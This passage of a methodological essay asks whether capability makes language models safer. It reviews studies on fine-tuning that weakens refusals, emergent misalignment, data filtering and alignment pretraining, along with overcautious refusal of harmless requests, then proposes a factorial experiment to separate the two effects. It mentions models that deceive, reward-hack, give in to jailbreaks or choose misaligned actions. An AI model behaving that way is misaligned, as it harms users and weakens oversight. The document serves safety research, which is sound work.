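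These studies also don't measure size and reasoning time on a common capability scale. Extra reasoning may have helped o1 more than extra parameters helped Pythia because it raised capability more, because capability gained by reasoning has a different effect, or because OpenAI had trained o1 in how to use the time.

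## Experiments that change the training and keep the size fixed

Training a bigger model on the same data shows how size affects safety. Other experiments keep the size fixed and change the training. Some researchers have added training that improves a skill but contains nothing about safety. Others have added or removed safety-related training and checked how this affected capability.

Most of these experiments compare versions of the same model, so the equation for two successive models, $\Delta S = b\,\Delta C + g\,\Delta T + \Delta e$, applies again. Here the researchers deliberately change the training. If capability stays the same, ΔC is zero, which leaves g, the effect of training, in the equation but removes b, the effect of capability. A change in safety, however large, is then no evidence about b. So for each experiment we need to know whether measured capability changed.

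### Harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. They used Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers, and Dolly, a similar set of about 14,600. They first deleted any examples that seemed to concern safety, including 1,902 from Alpaca.

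After one pass through the data, each model answered 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly.

Measured capability fell after the Alpaca training. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, dropped from 8.00 to 6.68. Someone who ignored the training would see capability and safety fall together and might conclude that capability had been keeping the model safe.

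The new examples more likely weakened the model's tendency to refuse. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples into Alpaca, the share of worst-graded answers was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. Mixing in 1,000 did not lower the share further, and none of the mixtures brought it back to 5.5%.

Longer training on Alpaca made GPT-3.5 Turbo look somewhat safer. After five passes, 23.0% of its answers got the worst grade. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the examples and become worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones. This is another case of measurement overlap, because the judge gives its worst grade only to answers that fulfil the request.

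### Reasoning training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined three models with 32 billion parameters that other teams had trained to reason step by step. According to the paper, all three started from the same Qwen model, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Capability clearly rose in the three models. The researchers gave every model 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to judge the answers.

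Reasoning training raised accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, from 40.4% to between 49.5% and 58.6%. It also raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to between 29.5% and 60.4%. The models that gained more on GPQA also gave more harmful answers. With only three models, the rankings by GPQA gain and by harmful answers would match by chance one time in six.

One explanation is that better reasoning makes a model more willing to help with harm. Another is that the reasoning examples weakened its refusals, as Alpaca did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second can also explain the matching order, because a dataset that improves reasoning more may also change the model more. Huang and colleagues didn't train these models themselves, so they couldn't vary the amount of reasoning training while keeping the data the same.

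Other evidence favours the second explanation. When OpenAI's researchers gave o1 more time to reason without changing its parameters, attacks usually succeeded less often. The three safest of the 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* are also reasoning models. That study compared finished models, so it can't show why these three were safer, but they do combine strong reasoning with reliable refusals. The paper also warns that post-training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, may systematically weaken safety.

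*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites further studies in which training on worked reasoning damaged safety, including in models that handle images. So the damage seems common when the reasoning data contain no safety examples. Developers therefore have good reason to retest refusals after such training, but these results don't show how much of the damage comes from better reasoning and how much from the data.

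The harmful score also includes responses that don't help anyone do something dangerous. Huang and colleagues give an example that counts as harmful, in which the model reasons at length about what "the f word" is in Spanish and then answers correctly.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour on subjects that were not in the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven misalignment that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. The narrow data are usually unsafe themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) credits Betley and colleagues (2025) with the finding and cites later work that found it in realistic post-training.

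Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but found no strong examples. They did find that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The damage therefore seems to depend on what the model had learned earlier as well as on the new data.

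These findings concern alignment scores. They would be evidence about how capability affects those scores only if the narrow training also changed general capability, which it need not do. A model that gives worse advice about how to treat people may be as good at algebra as before. Emergent misalignment is better evidence that g can be large, since a small amount of data can change a model's behavior in many situations.

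Training "without safety content" may still affect a model's safety. If a dataset that the developer regards as purely technical contains examples of careless or harmful work, the model may learn more than the technique.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

General capability and knowledge of dangerous biology rise together in nearly every panel. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two can be separated by removing dangerous biology from the training text. It trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture.

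A program first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list based on hazardous biology papers. The strictest filter discarded all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A looser filter sent them to a classifier, which kept some. The models trained on filtered data repeated some of the remaining text, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

A model can get 46% of the WMDP exam's biology questions right by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never sees the options together.

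The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on these two tests, and the four filtered models averaged 29.9% to 31.0%. Guessing would give about 25%, so filtering removed roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of the score above guessing. On four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1% and the filtered models averaged 55.5% to 57.9%. Three of the four filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one, though differences this small could be due to chance.

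The strong negative correlation between WMDP safety scores and capability therefore depends on developers leaving dangerous text in the training data. If the developers of the most capable models filtered it out thoroughly, the correlation could weaken or reverse. A reader of Ren and colleagues' forum post predicted a similar effect from unlearning.

The filtered models aren't safer in every way. They could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Much more capable models might also work out some of the missing facts from related science.

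### Reading about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI systems in models' training data. Their models had the same size and almost the same training as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and their unfiltered model came from that study. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

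They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
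| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

For each scenario in the first column, the researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents about similar situations in which the AI behaves well, so training on them was close to practising for the test. The second column is better evidence because the model still improved from 40% to 6% when no documents matched the scenarios.

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had only a weak preference, and the model trained on text about badly behaved AI is hard to distinguish from one that guesses. The clearest result is that training on text about well-behaved AI gave the model a strong preference for the aligned answer. These models are too weak to test whether a model with that preference would act on it during a long task.

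All the models then received identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model's earlier training included many examples of it. This would be a case of effect modification, because the effect of pretraining text on safety would depend on the training that follows.

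The average score across seven capability benchmarks fell slightly, from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% for the model given text about well-behaved AI throughout its training. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of that difference may be random.

The lost capability is unlikely to explain why the model became safer. In another version, the researchers added the documents only during the last billion tokens of pretraining. That model averaged 47%, losing half as much capability, but it chose the misaligned action almost as rarely (15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%).

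The alignment pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment. Its benefits can therefore survive ordinary post-training but still not prevent misalignment when the later training data are harmful.

### Repairing ten failures at once

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026, covers more safety properties than the other studies. The researchers had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

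The researchers chose target models with room to improve. They also left out tests on which a model scored close to zero, because such a score might mean the model couldn't do the task at all. This reduces the overlap between safety and capability in the results. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the score on a safety benchmark that the agents had never seen.

The study checked how each method affected capability, using 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three benchmarks was entirely below the original model's.

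MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. The method for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) lowered GSM8K by 10 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points.

With so few questions, a method could lose around 11 to 13 points on a benchmark and still pass the check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse in capability. Picking the safest method among those that pass will also tend to favour methods that lose some points within this margin.

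None of the ten IFEval drops is statistically significant by itself, but together they are hard to explain by chance. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 tries. The ten results aren't fully independent, because some failures share a target model and its starting score. But even if each of the five target models is counted only once, all five would fall only about 3% of the time.

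The drop may partly reflect what the safety training taught. A model that has learned to ignore instructions planted in a document, or to hold its position when a user pushes back, may also follow some ordinary instructions less faithfully. Whether that is a loss of capability or a change in behaviour depends on how one defines capability.

### The safety tax

Researchers call the capability lost to safety training a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid it, defines the change in reasoning as

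$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

where $J_r$ is performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before safety training and $\theta$ for its parameters afterwards. There is a tax if the result is negative.

Huang and colleagues measured the tax by further training their three reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples. One set contained short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other contained long reasoning. Each cell below gives GPQA accuracy, followed by the share of harmful answers.

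| Reasoning model | Before safety training | With short refusals | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6%, 60.4% | 35.4%, 0.8% | 51.5%, 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | 55.6%, 50.7% | 40.4%, 6.3% | 54.5%, 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5%, 29.5% | 34.8%, 1.2% | 41.4%, 30.5% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but removed all the GPQA gain from reasoning training. The long examples removed less of that gain but also improved safety less. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer.

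The ten versions, including the original Qwen model, all have 32 billion parameters. Across the ten, the rank correlation between GPQA accuracy and safety, calculated from these figures, is −0.97, which is stronger than the correlation for hazardous biology in Ren and colleagues' panel. Reasoning training raised GPQA accuracy and lowered safety, and refusal training did the reverse, so the correlation could be just as strong if capability had no effect on safety.

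It's also unclear how much of the capability loss comes from the safety content. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than a point on MT-Bench after training on Alpaca, which contained no safety examples. Any short fine-tuning on narrow data might have caused some of the loss in Huang and colleagues' models. The fixed, brief reasoning in the refusal examples could also have taught the models to think less before answering science questions. Training another copy on 1,000 equally short answers about cooking or travel would show how much of the loss is specific to safety.

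*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as something that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. It cites a study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. "Inevitably" seems too strong for safety training in general. Filtering the pretraining data did not clearly reduce performance in *Deep Ignorance*, and performance fell only slightly in *Alignment Pretraining*.

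Even for fine-tuning, the size of the safety tax varies with the method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes a technique that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the shortest examples reduced reasoning ability the most.

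### The argument from dissociation

If capability alone determined safety, two equally capable models would be equally safe. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are a counterexample for hazardous knowledge, since filtering their training data substantially reduced it but barely changed their general scores. Tice and colleagues' models are close to a counterexample for choices in high-stakes scenarios. A developer therefore can't infer a model's safety from its capability, and can improve safety without waiting for a more capable model.

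This doesn't mean that capability has no effect. If a gardener gives two identical plants the same light but different amounts of water, and one grows taller, she learns that water affects growth, but not whether light does. Similarly, an experiment that changes training and leaves capability alone estimates g, and its result would be the same whether b was 0.6, zero or −0.2.

*PropensityBench* concludes that making models smarter does not inherently make them safer. That is therefore correct in one sense, since something else can outweigh whatever effect capability has. But a dissociation can't show whether capability helps at all, which a regulator might also want to know.

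The argument also depends on capability staying constant, which is hard to confirm. If a check can miss a ten-point drop, capability may have changed undetected, and the measured effect on safety would then include b multiplied by that change. The estimate of g is reliable only if that product is small.

The safety tax also confirms that safety training can affect capability. This would push the correlation across a panel of models downwards, by an amount that depends on the size of the tax, even if capability had no effect on safety. Suppose that models' benchmark averages have a standard deviation of 15 points before safety training, that half the models, chosen at random, then receive the training, and that safety depends only on whether they did. If the training lowers a model's average by 3 points, the correlation between capability and safety will be about −0.10. If it lowers the average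 by 31 points, as the short refusals did on average for s1.1 across three reasoning benchmarks, the correlation will be about −0.72.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to avoid a 31-point loss, so the loss in most released models is probably closer to the smaller figure. A loss that small could hide a weak positive correlation, but it couldn't produce the strong negative ones.

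## A design that would separate the two effects

A researcher can estimate the effects of capability training and safety training separately with a factorial experiment, which tests models given both kinds of training, each one alone, and neither. An experiment that changes only a model's training doesn't measure the effect of capability, and changing only the model's size mixes that effect with the other effects of size.

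### Four versions of one model

The researcher starts with copies of one base model and gives some only capability training, some only safety training, some both and some neither. Capability training might be reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, and safety training might be fine-tuning on examples of when to refuse. The four combinations are the cells of the experiment. Within a cell, the copies differ only in their random seed, a number that sets the order of the training examples and other random choices.

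Suppose the mean safety scores, out of 100, are as follows:

| | No safety training | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| No capability training | 40 | 70 |
| Capability training | 44 | 82 |

Capability training adds 4 points without safety training and 12 with it, so its average effect is 8. Safety training adds 30 points without capability training and 38 with it, so its average effect is 34. The interaction is the difference between 12 and 4, which is also 8, and it measures effect modification.

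The researcher decides which copies get which training, so a developer's budget or a model's release date can't explain the differences. A regulator considering whether to drop a safety-training requirement should look at the 4, and a developer that will do the safety training anyway should look at the 12.

Suppose outsiders see only the models with neither kind of training and the models with both. The models with both score 42 points higher on safety, but those two scores alone can't show how much each kind of training contributed. If the other two groups had scored 35 (capability training only) and 90 (safety training only), the gap would still be 42, but capability training would lower the safety score by 5 points without safety training and by 8 with it.

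The correlation also depends on which cells are in the panel, even when the effects of the training are the same. Calculated from the cell means, the correlation between capability training and safety is 1 in a panel with only the "neither" and "both" models, −1 in a panel with only the other two cells, and about 0.23 in a panel with equal numbers from all four.

### How many runs it takes

Two models with identical training except for the seed will usually get different safety scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of σ and there are n seeds per cell, the standard errors are

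$$\text{SE(average effect)} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{SE(interaction)} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences, and each of those comes from only half of the models.

Suppose the researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. An effect of size Δ must then be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the power). With σ = 4 and Δ = 8, the numbers of seeds per cell are

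$$n_{\text{average}} = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 4}{8}\right)^2 \approx 2 \qquad n_{\text{interaction}} = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 2 \times 4}{8}\right)^2 \approx 8$$

That makes 8 runs for the average effect and 32 for the interaction. Detecting an interaction of 4 points would require about 32 seeds per cell, or 128 runs.

These figures come from a normal approximation, which overstates power for so few runs because the researcher also has to estimate σ from the data. With two seeds per cell, the actual power for the average effect is a little under 60%, and three seeds per cell would raise it above 80%. The interaction needs nine seeds instead of eight.

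A standard deviation of 4 is invented but plausible. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4. Some of that variation comes from randomness in the answers, which a researcher can reduce with little extra work by testing each model more than once.

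Skipping the repeated runs can lead to unsupported conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training models to reason in Greek, trained one configuration with three seeds and found that the variation in accuracy invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds for each version, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

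Testing one model per cell on thousands of prompts, rather than a few, measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much a model from another training run would differ.

Changing only the post-training seed also leaves out the variation from pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 75 base models with a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave each base model the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models gave in to jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, 23.4% of the time they got the opposite order from the one they got using all six models per dataset.

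Using a single base model for all 32 runs could give a precise answer that doesn't hold for another base model trained on the same data. It would be better to split the runs across four base models, with two seeds per cell for each. Comparing cells within each base model controls for how safe that model was to begin with. The spread between the four results gives some idea of how much the effect of capability training depends on the base model.

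### Checking that the right thing changed

A manipulation check tests whether an intervention changed what the researcher meant to change and nothing else. Here the researcher needs to confirm that capability rose, using benchmarks unlike the training problems, and that it rose by a similar amount with and without safety training. The increases may differ because safety training can reduce capability, an effect called the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* found that this effect grows with the number of ordinary safety examples.

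Suppose capability training raises the capability score by 10 points without safety training but only 6 with it. The safety gains of 4 and 12 points are then 0.4 and 2.0 points per point of capability gained. If capability training affects safety only through capability, the interaction is stronger than the raw scores suggest.

The amount of safety training also has to stay the same. If both kinds of data share a fixed total, adding maths examples means removing safety examples. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, varied a mixture in this way for a model with 4 billion parameters. With no unsafe prompts, attacks succeeded 47% of the time. With only unsafe prompts, attacks never succeeded, but the model refused 88% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and its average score on general tasks fell to 45%. These results are useful for choosing a mixture, but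 they can't separate the effect of more safety data from the effect of less general data.

The copies that miss one kind of training should get an equal amount of training on neutral data, since almost any fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which tests a way of removing training examples that damage safety, shows how much a control can change the interpretation. Its Qwen model scored 46.1 on following instructions after training on the filtered data, compared with 37.2 on the full data. But a model trained after random examples were removed scored 45.2, so almost none of the gain depended on which examples the method chose. Random removal did not reproduce the safety gain. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 37.0% of the time after the filtering, 47.7% on the full data and 52.0% after random removal.

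It isn't obvious what counts as neutral data. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the questions in two ordinary instruction datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This damaged safety far less than fine-tuning on the datasets' original answers. A careful study would therefore fine-tune one copy of a model on its own answers, which may be a good control for the process of fine-tuning, and another on ordinary text from other sources, to control for learning something new.

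The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and also to decline questions they couldn't answer. General capability fell substantially when the safety training came first, but was preserved when it came second. The simplest solution is to use the same order throughout, though testing both would show whether the result depends on the order.

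Finally, the researcher should raise capability in several ways, for example with maths problems, coding problems and additional pretraining, to see whether they all change safety by a similar amount.

### Measuring safety in the four cells

If the test counts failed attempts as safe, capability training will look worse for safety than it is. The researcher should therefore record separately whether the model refused, tried and failed, or gave useful help. A harmless version of each task, with the same difficulty, would show whether the model could have done the original.

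Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count useless answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions and yes/no reading questions. Some of the models then responded to harmful requests with a single letter or word, and the automated judge rated many of these answers as unsafe. They also found that two judges could support different conclusions, because one looked for refusals and the other for harmful content. So the experiment needs a check that answers are coherent, and people should read a sample of them.

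The safety test must leave room for improvement. If both safety-trained cells scored 100, capability training would appear to make no difference between them, whatever its real effect. In the agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues, for example, 11 of the 22 models in the original jailbreak results refused every request.

The training data shouldn't contain the test questions or close copies of them. *Tulu 3* (2024) is an openly published post-training recipe whose developers checked for eight-token sequences shared by test questions and training prompts. They also set aside benchmarks that they didn't use while developing the recipe. The attacks should also be the same for every model in the factorial experiment, but an attack tuned on the model in one cell would make the models in other cells look safer. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one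 model remained the most effective on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs.

With several safety properties, judges and ways of raising capability, some comparison will probably look impressive by chance. The researcher should choose the main outcome, and how to interpret it, before training begins. Wang and colleagues did something similar before expanding their panel. They predicted that the correlation between capability and avoiding misaligned actions would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude the earlier estimate of −0.44. The correlation fell within the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44, so only half of the prediction was correct. Without the stated prediction, they could easily have reported only the successful half.

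The plan should also state the scale used to measure the interaction, because changing the scale can reverse the result. Suppose capability training raises the safety score from 50 to 60 out of 100 in models without safety training, and from 90 to 94 in models with it. The safety-trained models gain fewer points (4 rather than 10), but a larger share of their failures is removed (40% rather than 20%).

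### Studies that come close

*Tulu 3* reports three of the four cells. It compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the full set of examples with one version trained without the maths data and another trained without the safety data.

| Safety score | Without safety data | With safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Without maths data | Not reported | 93.5 |
| With maths data | 74.7 | 93.1 |

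Adding the maths data raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.1% to 76.2% and lowered the safety score by only 0.4 points in models that also had the safety data. The developers describe safety as generally "orthogonal" to the other skills. However, without the fourth cell, we can't tell whether maths training would affect the safety of a model with no safety data. The experiment also didn't test general capability, because MMLU scores hardly changed (62.2 without the maths data and 62.1 with it). Nor did the developers replace the missing examples with neutral ones.

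In the 2022 Anthropic study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues tested four types of model at three sizes each. One type had no safety measures beyond a basic prompt. They paid 324 people to try to make the models behave badly, and assigned models to them at random. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack. Size made no clear difference for the other three types. This is an interaction between size and safety training, and the adversarial training experiments by Howe and colleagues have a similar structure.

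But Ganguli and colleagues also made the reward model larger whenever they made the trained model larger, so the safety training may have improved with size. Another type of model generated 16 answers and used the same reward models to pick the least harmful. It didn't become harder to attack with size, which counts against this explanation. But it was the hardest type to attack at every size, so it may have had little room to improve.

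Zhao and colleagues used the closest recent design. They compared Qwen3 base models with versions that had been through "safety mid-training", an extra stage between pretraining and post-training that combines safety and general reasoning. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning, either on a mixture of safety and general prompts or on general prompts alone. For the 4-billion-parameter model, leaving out the safety prompts lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points without mid-training and by 1.4 points with it.

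Mid-training taught the model safety as well as general capabilities. Before any post-training, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general tasks from 47.6% to 73.1% and lowered attack success from 34.1% to 6.6%. Either change could explain the better retention of safety.

The paper's fine-tuning results are also less consistent than its reinforcement learning results. The table shows how much attack success rose when the fine-tuning data contained no safety examples instead of an equal mixture. Each model generated its own reasoning examples.

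| Model size | Ordinary base model | After safety mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | +9.1 points | +2.3 points |
| 4 billion | +2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| 8 billion | −1.0 points | +1.7 points |

Mid-training protected the smallest model, made almost no difference to this change in the middle one, and appears to have had the opposite effect in the largest. The mid-trained models were still safer overall at every size. The researchers ran fine-tuning once per mixture. If the standard deviation across seeds were 4 points, an interaction estimated from single runs would have a standard error of 8 points, larger than any difference between the two columns.

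Zhao and colleagues also mid-trained a version on general data alone. Post-training that version and the ordinary base model, each with and without safety data, would come very close to the full design.

### Could anyone afford it?

For small models, the experiment needs only modest computing time. Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a workstation with four graphics processors. Reinforcement learning took 17 to 19 hours, fine-tuning about 1.6 hours, and a full set of tests one to two hours. At about 21 hours per run, the 8-run experiment would take a week and the 32-run experiment four weeks.

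Fine-tuning at the scale of *Tulu 3* is also affordable for many research groups. Its 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, the price *Olmo 3* (2025) uses to calculate its own costs, the missing fourth cell would cost under $400 and 32 runs about $12,000. The 70-billion-parameter version took 50 hours on 64 processors, so 32 runs would cost about $205,000.

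Long reinforcement learning is much more expensive. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, continued one run of their 32-billion-parameter model for 21 days on 224 processors, or about $226,000 at the same price. Eight such runs would cost $1.8 million and 32 would cost $7.2 million. Experiments that change the pretraining data are even harder to repeat, because each run starts from scratch. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 processor-hours.

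So the cost objection is strong for large models and weak for small ones. Researchers could reduce the cost by starting with three seeds per cell, which is enough to detect the average effect, and adding more only if the interaction matters for the decision. They would need to decide in advance when to add runs, because stopping as soon as a result becomes significant produces too many false positives.

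### Small models and frontier models

Results from a 4-billion-parameter model may not apply to a frontier model. A small model can't carry out a long plan to deceive its developers, for example, so repeating the experiment wouldn't show how capability training affects that behaviour. Even for simpler properties, such as refusing harmful requests, the interaction could change with model size.

Researchers can test whether a result holds for larger models by repeating the experiment at several model sizes. If the capability effect is 8 points at 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, they can predict the effect at 32 billion and check it with a smaller experiment at that size. A successful prediction would justify more confidence about somewhat larger models, though extrapolating to frontier models would remain uncertain. If the effect changed sign between 4 and 8 billion parameters, extrapolating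 it to larger models would be unjustified.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to handle harmful requests, one based on refusing and the other on giving the most helpful answer that is still safe. In a controlled experiment, the two models had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. The paper reports generally similar patterns when it compares two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in safety training but also in data, architecture and capability. This is encouraging, but with so many differences, the production models could have matched the experiment for other reasons.

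### When one reward serves both purposes

Developers often train capability and safety with a single reward, so training only one of them may seem artificial. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, used a reward model that scored both helpfulness and harmlessness, because a model can be harmless by refusing to help.

The data behind a single reward model can sometimes be separated. Ganguli and colleagues collected judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness through separate interfaces, so a researcher with such data could train two reward models and use either or both. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the judge scored answers to general prompts only on the task, so removing the safety prompts also removed the safety reward.

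The separation may still be incomplete, because people judging helpfulness might mark down an answer that explains how to hurt someone. The "capability only" cell would then contain some safety training. The researcher can check by using the helpfulness reward model to score pairs of answers to harmful requests, one a refusal and one a useful reply. If the refusal consistently scores higher, capability training with that reward includes some safety training.

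For a developer who will always use a combined reward, the researcher could add a fifth cell trained with that reward and compare it with the cell that gets both kinds of training separately. A difference would mean that the combined reward has an effect that the two separate rewards don't.

Some researchers want capability and safety to be hard to separate. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post about the safetywashing study, says that the ideal would be training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. A factorial experiment could identify such a technique. In the invented example, the safety training comes closer to this ideal than no safety training does, because it raises the effect of capability training from 4 points to 12.

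### What is possible with existing models

A developer that does its safety training last may already have three of the four cells: the model before capability training, the model after capability training, and the finished model, which has had both capability and safety training. To fill the fourth, the developer only needs to give the same safety training to a saved copy from before capability training. This version of the design lacks a neutral-data control and has only one run per cell, but it could reveal a large effect with one additional safety-training run.

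Developers also repeat parts of post-training for other reasons. *Olmo 3* describes running each stage several times to find the best settings, and *Tulu 3* describes trying several seeds and keeping the best model of each size. Runs that differ only in seed can serve as repeats if the developer includes all of them. Including only the best runs would make the variation between seeds look smaller than it is, and could bias the comparison if the developer searched harder in some cells than in others.

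Outside researchers can't do this with closed models, but Olmo 3 is a good starting point. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that Olmo 3's instruction-following and reasoning versions branch from one shared model. Researchers could give copies of that shared model reasoning training, safety training, both, or neither.

Researchers could do a cheaper study with the models that Chang and colleagues released. The 75 base models in the main comparison have the same number of parameters and received the same amount of pretraining and the same safety training. A researcher could measure the capability of each base model and check whether the more capable ones were safer after safety training. Differences in safety training couldn't explain the result, although the pretraining data could still affect capability and safety separately. Comparing only models pretrained on the same dataset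 would remove that problem, but their capabilities may be too similar to show much.

For models whose pretraining data are secret, researchers can adapt the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who trained every model on the same exam practice questions because retraining them all from scratch was infeasible. Researchers could take two saved versions of each open model, from before and after a stage of capability training, and train both on the same safety examples. Testing both versions before and after the safety training would fill the four cells for each model family. Developers of open models could make this much easier by publishing more of the versions they save during post-training.
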